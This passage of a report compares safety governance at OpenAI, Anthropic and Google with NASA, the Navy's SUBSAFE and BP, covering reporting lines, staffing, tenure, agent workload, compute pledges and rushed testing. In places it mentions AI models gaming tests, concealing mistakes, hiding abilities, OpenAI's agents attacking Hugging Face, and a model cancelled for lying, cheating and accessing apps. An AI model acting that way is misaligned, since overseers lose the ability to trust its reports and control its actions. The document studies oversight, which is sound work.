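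Discovery launched that July and shed another large piece of foam, which missed the shuttle. NASA then grounded the fleet for almost a year. In all, NASA flew 22 shuttle missions between the loss of Columbia and the shuttle's retirement in 2011 without losing another crew. This record is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 shuttle flights. At that rate, it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 flights safely without changing anything.

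In 2017, NASA began an internal review of whether its technical authorities still met the Columbia board's intent. According to NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), the review team first recommended narrowing the authorities' formal scope, but NASA's leaders kept the scope and the independent funding after hearing from the rest of the agency. They also ordered staff to clarify the authorities' roles and explain more clearly how an employee could take a disagreement to senior managers, which suggests that some people still did not know this 15 years after the accident. According to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*, technical authority now passes from the administrator through headquarters and the center directors to selected individuals.

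NASA's separate authorities more recently failed to keep a program's interests out of a risk assessment. In 2024, two astronauts flew to the International Space Station in Boeing's Starliner capsule, which developed helium leaks and thruster failures. NASA chartered an independent investigation, which found leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns as well as hardware failures. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, one root cause was the agency's wish to keep two companies able to carry crews, which influenced its assessment of Starliner's risks. The Space Review's account of the findings' release in February 2026 quotes Administrator Jared Isaacman as saying that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds". But NASA did eventually refuse to risk the crew's return in Starliner. It brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts came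 home on a SpaceX vehicle.

### The submarine model

The Columbia board took much of its advice from the US Navy. In April 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. Two months later, the navy started SUBSAFE, a program to make sure submarines could keep water out and recover from flooding. The navy limited how deep a submarine could dive until it passed a new certification.

SUBSAFE divides authority among three groups. Program managers build and maintain the submarines and have to consider cost and schedule. A technical authority owns the safety requirements, and a third organization checks that the work complies with them. A program manager who wants to relax a requirement needs approval from both of the other groups and cannot pressure them by cutting their budgets. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressure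 and granted few exceptions, while thousands of the shuttle's most critical parts flew under waivers.

The navy has never lost a submarine certified under SUBSAFE. It lost another submarine, the USS Scorpion, in 1968, but that one was not yet fully certified. This record is better evidence than NASA's because it covers many vessels over decades. But SUBSAFE also brought stricter design rules and thorough training about past accidents, so we can't attribute the record to the division of authority alone.

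The board also studied the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently verified US Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial ones. The rockets and customers differed, so the gap only suggests that independent verification helped. The more useful lesson is that independent staff can start work before the product is finished. The corporation's verifiers started when the air force was setting design requirements, stayed through the countdown and studied the results after the flight.

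### BP and the question of who reports to whom

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has studied both of BP's major American disasters, argues that companies try too hard to change employees' attitudes. In *Organising for Safety* (2019), he argues that a company's structure produces its culture, and that decentralized companies tend to let production override safety. He says in *Why 'safety cultures' don't work* that campaigns aimed at frontline workers often disappoint. He told Safety Solutions that a company should instead have a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive and has the authority to impose safe ways of working.

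BP's Texas City refinery had a process safety manager who understood the danger of explosions. But that manager reported to the head of health, safety and environment, who had little interest in the subject and concentrated on personal injuries, according to Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion*. The process safety manager had no direct line to the refinery's leader.

BP was still decentralized in April 2010, when a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers. Its safety experts had very little power and lacked strong reporting lines to the center, according to Hopkins's analysis in Understanding Society's *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018). *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, by Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, explains that when an engineer proposed a safer practice, the local manager immediately weighed it against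 cost and production, without a senior engineer first judging whether it was technically right. Experts at headquarters wrote guidelines but did not check how the sites used them.

That September, BP announced a central safety and operational risk unit whose head, Mark Bly, would report to the incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley. The unit placed its own specialists in BP's operating businesses, audited those businesses against common standards, and could intervene in their technical work. BP later reported far fewer serious leaks, but it had also sold many facilities, including the Texas City refinery, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop was due to the new unit.

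BP's unit shows that where people sit and whom they report to are separate decisions. A specialist can work beside the engineers every day while someone at headquarters sets the specialist's pay. Monteiro and colleagues argue that a safety manager's main reporting line usually runs to whoever selects the manager, sets the manager's goals and judges the results. If that person heads a business unit, the central safety office becomes a group of advisers whom the unit can choose not to consult.

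Their direct evidence comes from one oil and gas company, which they chose because it was highly decentralized. That evidence can show how decentralization causes trouble, but not how often. They acknowledge that decentralized companies can be safe and that centralized ones can overload senior managers and slow decisions.

### The case for embedding

The best argument for putting safety staff inside product teams is that the most important safety decisions come early. Suppose engineers plan to train a model by rewarding it whenever its code passes a set of tests. A safety researcher at the planning meeting might point out that the model could earn the same reward by altering the tests. The engineers could fix this in an afternoon. A separate team that received the finished model might find the cheating months later, after the company had used most of its compute and promised the model to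 customers.

Embedded staff also know more about the product, which is why Google's responsibility staff feared losing contact with Gemini's developers. NASA's safety staff often argued with program engineers who had more information and better analysts, and an independent team at an AI developer could face the same disadvantage.

Embedding can also keep engineers from treating safety as somebody else's job. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion program makes its technical engineers responsible for safety instead of leaving it to a separate group of overseers. The program had logged more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident when the Columbia board studied it. TNW wrote in its August 2026 article on OpenAI's Preparedness team that a central risk team can become a place where a company files warnings without acting on them. Many security teams have moved closer to engineers for that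 reason.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, argued for involving safety teams early in development when he put the company's safety teams under a research executive in July 2026. On this view, a team that acts mainly as a final checkpoint misses its best chances to make the model safer.

Chen's argument is sound within limits, and the Columbia board's criticism of remote safety specialists supports it. But Goldin's theory at NASA was also that the people doing the work should be responsible for its quality. NASA's Kennedy Space Center put its quality staff inside the department that prepared shuttles for flight, and the board worried that these staff would become too familiar with the work to judge it critically.

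### The power to delay a release

TNW reported that critics of Chen's decision worried about losing leverage over releases. A tester may find an alarming result three days before a launch and have to take it to a manager whose success depends on launching and who may also decide the tester's next promotion. Even if nobody threatens the tester, they may run the test once more, describe the result a little more mildly or decide that it can wait for the next version. At Boeing, many employees who certified aircraft on the regulator's behalf reported undue pressure.

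Safety staff who work inside product teams can prevent the problems they foresee, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only by testing it after training. Someone therefore still needs the power to stop a release, especially if the worst dangers appear late. But if most dangers come from training choices that a knowledgeable colleague could correct, losing close contact with developers may do more harm than losing some independence. The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of danger in mind.

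For this reason, OpenAI's July reorganization could improve ordinary safety work while making rare, expensive objections less likely to succeed. Counting the tests completed or the problems fixed during training would not reveal the second effect.

### Independent in what way?

A company can make its safety staff independent in some respects and leave them dependent in others. Five matter most:

- **Reporting line:** who gives the staff their tasks and hears their warnings.
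- **Budget:** who decides how many people, tests and computers they get. NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle program most clearly here.
- **Power to stop work:** whether they can block a launch themselves or only advise against it.
- **Access to information:** whether they can see the designs and data, and have the skills to analyze them.
- **Career path:** who appraises and promotes them, and whether safety work leads to senior jobs. At NASA, safety careers had lost prestige.

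The table compares four structures in their usual form.

| Structure | Reporting line | Budget | Power to stop work | Access to information | Career path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded staff (Kennedy's quality staff) | Delivery manager | Delivery team's | Has to persuade the manager | Best, through daily contact | Delivery manager decides |
| Embedded staff with central advisers (BP before 2010) | Delivery manager, with a dotted line to the center | Mostly delivery team's | Center can advise | Good in the team, poor at the center | Mostly delivery manager decides |
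| Central staff placed in delivery teams (BP after 2010) | Head of safety | Central | Head of safety can intervene | Good, if the team cooperates | Head of safety decides |
| Separate technical authority (SUBSAFE) | Outside the program | Separate from the program | Can refuse exceptions | Needs formal rights and its own experts | Outside the program |

Placing central safety staff in delivery teams looks like the best compromise for an AI developer, since it keeps most of the benefits of embedding without giving the launch manager control of the tester's career. But this arrangement is easy to weaken. Staff who spend years with one team may come to share its assumptions, though rotation can help. And if the head of safety reports to the head of research, safety staff again answer to someone responsible for delivery. The navy's nuclear program regularly sends senior headquarters staff into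 the field, and its director serves for at least eight years, long enough to see the results of most decisions.

A separate technical authority is stronger, but it needs clear standards to enforce. Without them, it may have to argue about each release from scratch with people who know the product better.

### Where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fit

None of the three developers matches a single row in the table. Each has published more about who approves a model than about who pays or promotes the people who test it.

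| Developer | Where safety testers work | Who approves a release | Check by the board | Closest structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Under a vice president of research and safety | Senior executives, advised by an internal safety group | A committee can stop a release | Embedded staff, plus a separate power to stop |
| Anthropic | The Frontier Red Team is in the Anthropic Institute | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, under the October 2024 policy | The board hears about serious violations | Central staff, plus an officer who also leads research |
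| Google | Many in global affairs, under the September 2026 plan | A forum inside Google DeepMind | Not public | Separate reporting line, with no published power to stop |

OpenAI's safety staff work closely with the teams that build the product, while its Safety and Security Committee has independent power at board level. But the committee depends on employees for information, and the safety teams report through research. A warning that a research executive considers minor might never reach the directors. It would help if the head of safety could report directly to the committee, particularly if the committee also had a say in appointing and dismissing that person.

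Anthropic gives more formal authority to one person, its responsible scaling officer, who oversees the company's safety framework. In October 2024, it gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Under the version of the framework that took effect that month, the officer shares release decisions with the chief executive, takes anonymous reports of violations and must tell the board about serious ones. Anthropic has since revised the framework, so some details may have changed.

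As a co-founder, Kaplan understands the models better than a typical safety manager would and can contradict the chief executive without much fear of dismissal. But he also helps lead research, which gives him a stake in the models succeeding. Under SUBSAFE, the person who judges whether work meets the requirements does not also manage the program, and the Columbia board criticized a similar overlap of roles at the Johnson Space Center. The risk at Anthropic is lower if other people do the testing and can reach Anthropic's board without going through Kaplan.

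Google's planned transfer gives many testers a separate reporting line, but the company has not published rules on whether they can insist on seeing a model early or whether the approval forum has to wait for their results.

An auditor with access to internal records could settle many of these questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine how developers make safety decisions as well as how their models behave. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to run OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. The auditors would read governance records, interview staff and check how much compute each kind of work receives. But a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can recreate the relationship that NASA's shuttle program had with its safety staff. The paper therefore calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before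 moving between auditing and industry jobs, and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

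## Has safety work kept pace with growth in staff and computing power?

A safety team can keep its people and authority and still fall behind if the rest of the company grows faster. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the figures from the company's registration filing. OpenAI filed its listing papers confidentially, so it has no public filing with a comparable number.

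Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its staff. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. The later prospectus shows $33.2 billion over nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). For OpenAI, the best public figure is annualized revenue, which scales recent revenue up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) puts it at more than $40 billion in August 2026. It also cites a report that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by the end of July. That fits the prospectus fairly well. If the prospectus covers January to September, Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $68 billion a year.

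Compute has also grown faster than staff. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, from the research group Epoch AI.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | About 5,300 (September 30, 2026) | No figure in a public filing |
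| Annualized revenue, summer 2026 | Reportedly $65 billion | Over $40 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure spending | $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026; nearly $10 billion in the third quarter | No figure in a public filing |
| Growth in compute spending | About 4 times a year | About 3 times a year |

Anthropic's headcount has multiplied by about 2.7 each year since the end of 2024. If compute spending quadruples each year, compute spending per employee rises by about half annually. A safety team that grew as fast as the company would have more compute to oversee per person each year. Growth also brings in money that could pay for more testers, but Anthropic has already promised much of its future income to suppliers. Its prospectus shows $900.9 billion in committed infrastructure spending.

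### How many people work on safety?

No reliable public figure exists for the share of staff who work on safety at either company. The available figures measure different things. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate for OpenAI covered only AGI safety staff, who do part of what an outsider might call safety work. Microsoft's 2023 total for responsible AI included more part-time contributors than full-time staff. The responsibility staff Google planned to move in 2026 belonged to one group, and other safety researchers stayed in Google DeepMind.

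The share of staff who work on safety can vary several-fold depending on who is counted. Imagine a developer with 5,000 employees, including 100 safety researchers, 50 people who test models for dangerous abilities, 150 who enforce the rules for customers and 200 who protect the company's systems. Counting only the researchers gives a share of 2 percent. Adding the testers makes it 3 percent, and counting all four groups makes it 10 percent. The company could therefore report a rise from 3 to 10 percent by counting more groups, without hiring anyone.

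A useful figure would count each group separately, in full-time equivalents, on at least two dates. Even then, total staff may be the wrong comparison. Anthropic has hired heavily in sales, finance and recruiting, and hiring another salesperson probably creates less work for a tester than training another model does. Major releases per tester and serious alerts per person on call might measure the workload better.

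### How growth shortens experience

Fast hiring also changes how long the average employee has been in the company. Suppose a company grows at a steady rate *g* and its employees leave at a steady rate *a*. A certain time *s* ago, it had only e^(−gs) times as many people as today, and a fraction e^(−as) of those people are still there. The share of today's staff with more than *s* of service is therefore e^(−(g+a)s). Setting that share to one half gives the median tenure:

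median tenure = ln 2 / (g + a)

Here ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. A mature company that grows 5 percent a year and loses 10 percent of its staff annually has a median tenure of about 4.6 years. If nobody leaves, a company that doubles every nine months has a median tenure of nine months, because half the staff arrived during the last doubling, and departures shorten it further.

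Investor Paul Kedrosky estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's median tenure was roughly nine months, as EconoTimes reported. Anthropic has not published its own figure, but the estimate can be checked against the headcounts in its filing. Its staff grew from 940 to 5,300 in 21 months, a factor of about 5.6, so *g* is about 0.082 a month. The formula gives a median tenure of 8.4 months if nobody left, or about 7.3 months if 15 percent of the staff left each year.

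Growth was probably not steady. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the company tripled in size in the last year. That is faster than the 21-month average and implies a median tenure of about 7.6 months if nobody left. For the median to be nine months, Anthropic would have needed about 2,650 employees at the end of 2025, half its September 2026 total. Kedrosky's estimate of nine months is therefore about right and, if anything, slightly too long. This calculation doesn't independently confirm his estimate, though, because he also based it on the company's young age and rapid growth.

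Whether or not growth was steady, at most 940 of the 5,300 people, or 18 percent, could have worked at Anthropic at the end of 2024. Even fewer were there in September 2023, when the company published its first safety framework.

The company-wide median may not apply to safety teams, which could have grown more slowly or kept people longer. But time in the current job is often shorter than time at the company, because transfers, like resignations, take people out of teams. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that Anthropic employees with at least a year of service were 50 percent more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025.

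New employees may have long experience in their field. Jan Leike already knew his subject when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and a security engineer may arrive with 20 years of practice. New employees mostly lack knowledge of the particular company, such as which test gave misleading results last time, who can stop a launch, or why a strange rule exists. The mapping exercises that HSE recommends depend on people who know such things.

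### What inexperience does to safety

There is strong evidence that new workers get hurt more often. In *Trial by fire*, Breslin and Smith (2006) studied Ontario injury claims that involved time off work. They found that workers in their first month in a job had the highest claim rate, even after accounting for age, sex, occupation and industry. New workers may not know where the dangers are and may be reluctant to ask.

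This evidence concerns personal injuries, and an AI developer's staff mostly work at desks. The Longford explosion also showed that personal injuries are a poor guide to major accidents. Major accidents are too rare for researchers to compare rates between new and experienced staff, so the evidence on them comes from investigations of individual cases.

One such case is the Continental Airlines DC-9 that crashed in November 1987 while taking off from Denver in snow with ice on its wings, killing 28 people. The captain had more than 12,000 flying hours but only 166 in that type of aircraft, and the first officer had only 36 hours in it. The US National Transportation Safety Board listed the lack of controls on crews of newly qualified pilots as a contributing factor. US rules now normally require at least one of an airliner's two pilots to have 75 hours of airline flying in that type.

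The Denver captain would have looked highly experienced on a résumé, as many of Anthropic's recruits do. The rule governs how pilots are paired, because one who knows the aircraft can correct another who does not. Fast growth makes teams of newcomers common. If half a company's employees have less than nine months' service and managers assign people at random, both members will be that new in a quarter of two-person teams. A developer could adopt a similar rule, for example by requiring each pre-release testing team to include someone who had worked on a previous release.

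Inexperienced people also did critical work at Hickson & Welch and in the assessment of Columbia's damage, after reorganizations that gave them too little support. The effect of their inexperience is hard to separate from that of the missing support, and the cases can't show how often inexperienced teams work safely.

Long experience can be dangerous too. The engineers who accepted growing damage to Challenger's seals were experienced specialists following their own precedents. A newcomer might have asked why the seals were supposed to stay undamaged. Rapid hiring could help an AI developer by bringing in people who ask such questions, if they feel able to ask and someone can still explain the answer. But if the people who argued over a safety limit have moved on, their successors may not know what doubts there were about it.

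### When agents work more hours than people

Headcounts also leave out a growing part of the work, because employees now give much of it to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* and found that by August 2026 its agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked.

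The researchers used employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, surveys and interviews with 17 employees, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary. The six-to-one ratio of agent hours to employee hours covers only sessions that an employee directed, including any helper agents those sessions launched. It excludes waits longer than 30 minutes, but some shorter idle periods may remain in the total. For employee hours, the researchers multiplied headcount by 40 hours a week. If employees actually worked 60 hours, the ratio would be four to one. When the researchers also counted agents that run without an employee directing them, agent hours had already passed employee hours in March, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026).

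In Anthropic's research organization, the ratio of agent time to human time was 19 to one, so each researcher was responsible for a great deal of activity they were not watching. Research was not necessarily going 19 times faster, because an hour of agent time may produce much more or much less than an hour of a person's time.

Wilmers and colleagues concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck. About 80 percent of the elapsed time in employees' sessions went by while an agent waited for a person. The researchers also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results by department:

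| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who read for all 168 hours of a week would get through less than half of the agents' output. Engineers don't need to read every word, since much of it describes intermediate steps and they can run automatic tests on the finished code, but they still have to decide what to check, and the agents give them little help. One engineer compared the agents to children, one of whom asks for help opening a juice box as urgently as another asks for help with a bleeding finger. Control room operators face the same difficulty when minor and serious alarms sound alike. If 30 agents are asking a safety tester for a decision and one of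 them has found that a model conceals its mistakes, the tester may get to that message last.

Employees have responded by building dashboards, writing instructions for agents and using some agents to review others. Wilmers and colleagues call this meta-work. Its share of employees' sessions rose from 10 to 22 percent, according to an automatic classification of 2,000 chat summaries. The share was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29 percent. The median employee also spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier, although some of the increase came from the company's growth.

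The study also has reassuring results about quality. The researchers compared code written by agents with code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the system, and found that engineers deleted or reversed both equally often. The comparison is careful, but people may give agents the tasks that are easiest to get right, and the main deletion measure covers only 90 days. A flaw that does no visible harm in that time would not appear in the results, and latent conditions often take longer than that to matter.

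Wilmers and colleagues also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. They found that adopters began to produce much more code, but acknowledge that adoption was not random. More code means more review and testing, so higher output can strain safety work even if quality per line stays the same. The study did not measure that strain, because the published results do not separate safety teams from other research and engineering staff.

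Safety researchers can also use agents to run more experiments, write tests faster and search other models' output for signs of deception. If their use of agents grows as quickly as it does elsewhere in the company, a small safety team might keep up with a much larger research organization. The limit would then be the number of experienced people who can tell whether an agent's safety result is right.

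*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), an earlier study that surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them, suggests how that limit could tighten. Some of them worried about losing the deep skills they needed to supervise the work of Claude, the company's AI model. A security engineer called one of Claude's proposals "really smart in the dangerous way", a flaw that only someone with experience would notice. Others said junior colleagues came to them less often because they asked Claude instead. These were self-reports from people using much weaker models than those of late 2026, so they are better evidence of what staff feared than of skills lost.

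Anthropic also reduced the junior share of its new technical employees from 27 percent in early 2025 to 9 percent in 2026. In the short run, this raises average experience and leaves fewer people to train. But Hochstein points out that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run short of senior engineers. Safety testing could have the same problem, because people learn which warnings to take seriously partly by working on ordinary ones for years.

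The study also contains some evidence of production pressure. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that one employee described "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible" and to use Claude for everything. A single remark does not show how widespread the feeling was, but its inclusion in a report by the company is notable.

Anthropic was about to present its product to investors, so it had reason to publish a striking account of it. Outside researchers questioned the company's motives and the report's framing in The Guardian, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). Anthropic released only summary figures, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the results. The suspicion about motives applies less to the claim about attention, because a company that sells agents gains little by reporting that its own staff cannot keep up with them.

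OpenAI has published less about its own workforce, but agents seem to be spreading there at least as fast. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that its researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was recently growing at that rate, which amounts to an eightfold increase in three months. Few safety teams could hire and train people that quickly, though growth that fast cannot last long. The figure measures the value of the computing involved, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's agent hours.

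### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

Safety researchers also need compute. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". People often shorten this to 20 percent of OpenAI's compute, but "to date" excluded any compute the company secured after the pledge.

In May 2024, shortly after OpenAI dissolved the team, Fortune reported that the company had never met the pledge. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that its share of computing power never came close to the promised 20 percent. They spoke anonymously, but Leike had written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Together, the two accounts are good evidence that the team got less than it needed.

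How far OpenAI fell short is less clear, because the wording allows several readings. If the company used compute C in the first year and tripled it annually, about the rate at which its compute spending has been growing, it would use C, 3C, 9C and 27C, or 40C over the four years.

| Reading of the pledge | Safety compute over four years | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the first year's compute, once | 0.2C | 0.5% |
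| A fifth of the first year's compute, every year | 0.8C | 2% |
| A fifth of each year's compute | 8C | 20% |

The wording best fits the smallest amount, although "secured" could also include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If it included all the computing the company would use in the first two years, 4C, a fifth would be 0.8C, or 2 percent of the four-year total. The real shares could be lower than those in the table because a dollar usually buys more computing each year, so computing grows faster than spending.

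On the smallest reading, the team's share would also have fallen every year without anyone deciding to cut it. Spread evenly over four years, 0.2C provides 0.05C a year, which is 5 percent of the company's compute in the first year, 1.7 percent in the second, 0.6 percent in the third and 0.2 percent in the fourth. OpenAI could have met the terms of its promise while safety research became a very small part of what it did.

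This also makes Fortune's report harder to interpret. If its sources compared the team's compute with everything OpenAI was using in early 2024, a share far below 20 percent would not by itself prove a broken promise. The rejected requests are stronger evidence, because the team evidently wanted to do work it could not get the chips for. The four years do not end until July 2027, and other teams at OpenAI have continued related research, so the company could still claim to meet the narrow version of the promise. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check this.

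In OpenAI's defense, a fixed amount of compute can be generous at first. A few dozen researchers with a fifth of the compute a leading developer had secured by 2023 would have been unusually well equipped, and many useful safety experiments need only small models. The pledge is less suited to studying the newest models, which take more compute to run and test as they get larger. A safety team studying those models would need a budget tied to the company's current compute.

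A safety budget can also grow while its share of spending shrinks. Suppose Anthropic had given safety research 10 percent of its compute spending in 2023, about $43 million, and 1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, nearly $100 million in three months. Safety researchers would have about nine times as much to spend per year, but a tenth of their former share. The company could truthfully announce the increase while a critic truthfully complained about the smaller share. To judge between them, an outsider would also need to know how many experiments and tests the safety team had asked to run and how many it had to drop for lack of compute.

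## Have commercial deadlines shortened testing or loosened safety rules?

A launch date can weaken safety work by leaving testers less time or giving executives a reason to relax the rules a model must meet. Several people involved in testing at OpenAI said they were given less time in 2024 and 2025 as the company hurried to release new models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have also loosened some of their rules, but the reasons on record are more about competitors than particular launch dates. There is also evidence against deadline pressure, since OpenAI slowed one model in August 2026 and shelved another in September.

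### From six months to a few days

In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, the first major model to go through the company's new safety framework. Three anonymous sources told The Washington Post, in a report republished by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests. The testers finished in one week. Before testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party, and one source said the company planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

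A representative of OpenAI's Preparedness team, also anonymous, gave a more favorable account. The representative said one week was enough to complete the tests, although the timing had been "squeezed". The team had held rehearsals in the weeks before and had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, executives had agreed to launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the results were alarming.

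That fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favor, because it let the company keep its launch date without ignoring a bad result. But the team also had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which advises executives on risk, that the group would have little time to analyze the findings. The deadline therefore reduced the time for judging the evidence as well as for collecting it. OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised to allow more time in the future.

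More than 100 outside testers also worked on GPT-4o from early March until late June, more than a month after the launch, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card*. OpenAI had held back some multimedia features, so some of the later testing may have covered abilities that customers did not yet have.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testing times had fallen much further. Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) reports that eight employees and outside testers said they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months. GPT-4's testers had six months in 2023, and one said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that a tester of the newer models called the shorter schedule "reckless".

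The complaints also concerned which models OpenAI tested. To find out how dangerous a model could become if misused, testers can fine-tune it, which means training it further on specialized data such as biology problems. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The company's safety report for o3-mini, for example, mentioned a biological task that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve, but gave no such result for newer models. Testers also worked on checkpoints, unfinished versions that engineers later changed, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

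OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could explain part of the change, but it does not resolve the complaint about fine-tuning, because testing an older model faster reveals little about a newer one.

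### Late and missing system cards

Some developers have also released models before publishing a system card, or without one. OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card in August 2024, almost three months after launching the model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the first version was an experimental release and that the company had done safety testing. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

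In 2023, Google and OpenAI both promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. When they released models without such reports in 2025, their explanations relied on terms they could interpret themselves. Google could call a model experimental while the public was using it, and OpenAI could decide which of its models were at the frontier. OpenAI's explanation that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model is at least plausible, because it was less capable than the company's best reasoning models at some tasks.

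When a model card comes out after the model, outsiders can't check the evidence before people start relying on the model. The delay may mean that nobody had enough time to write up the results, which would fit the other accounts of hurried launches, but it does not prove that the tests were late or poor.

### The pace in 2026

The most direct evidence from 2026 concerns monitoring. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The newspaper saw the employees' messages, so its account of the warning does not rest on memory alone. Two warnings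 are too few to establish how often executives put schedules ahead of monitoring.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra early in September and two other GPT-6 models later that month, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, resigned around the start of October and wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. OpenAI responded that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not outgrow its ability to manage them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

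Even so, the available figures do not show testing time falling steadily.

| OpenAI model | Reported time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Six months | Testing before release |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | One week | Tests for catastrophic risks |
| o3 (April 2025) | Days | Evaluations by staff and outside testers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | "Multiple weeks" | Finding weaknesses and strengthening defenses |
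| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Nearly four weeks | From the first warning about its hacking ability to the judgment that it was safe to release |

The 2026 figures come from OpenAI and include time spent fixing problems, while the o3 figures come from people who were unhappy with the schedule. Testing may have become longer again for the models OpenAI considers most dangerous, but showing this would require the company to publish comparable dates for each release.

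### Changes to the rules

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, scored a model's risk after safeguards and allowed a release only if the score was medium or lower. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI assesses how capable a model is and then whether its safeguards are sufficient. If they are, it can release a model with "High" capability. A model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified them.

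The April 2025 version also has a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions make the clause stricter than the headlines suggested, and outsiders should learn if OpenAI uses it, since OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment. However, OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the other conditions.

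Two further changes narrowed what OpenAI had to test. The framework stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company no longer promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models unless it was going to release their weights. The Financial Times had just accused OpenAI of neglecting that promise. The same version of the framework added some research topics, such as whether a model might hide its abilities during tests.

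Anthropic made a larger change. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. By October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI was therefore not the first to write such an exception. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause even if competitors did not. Time reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

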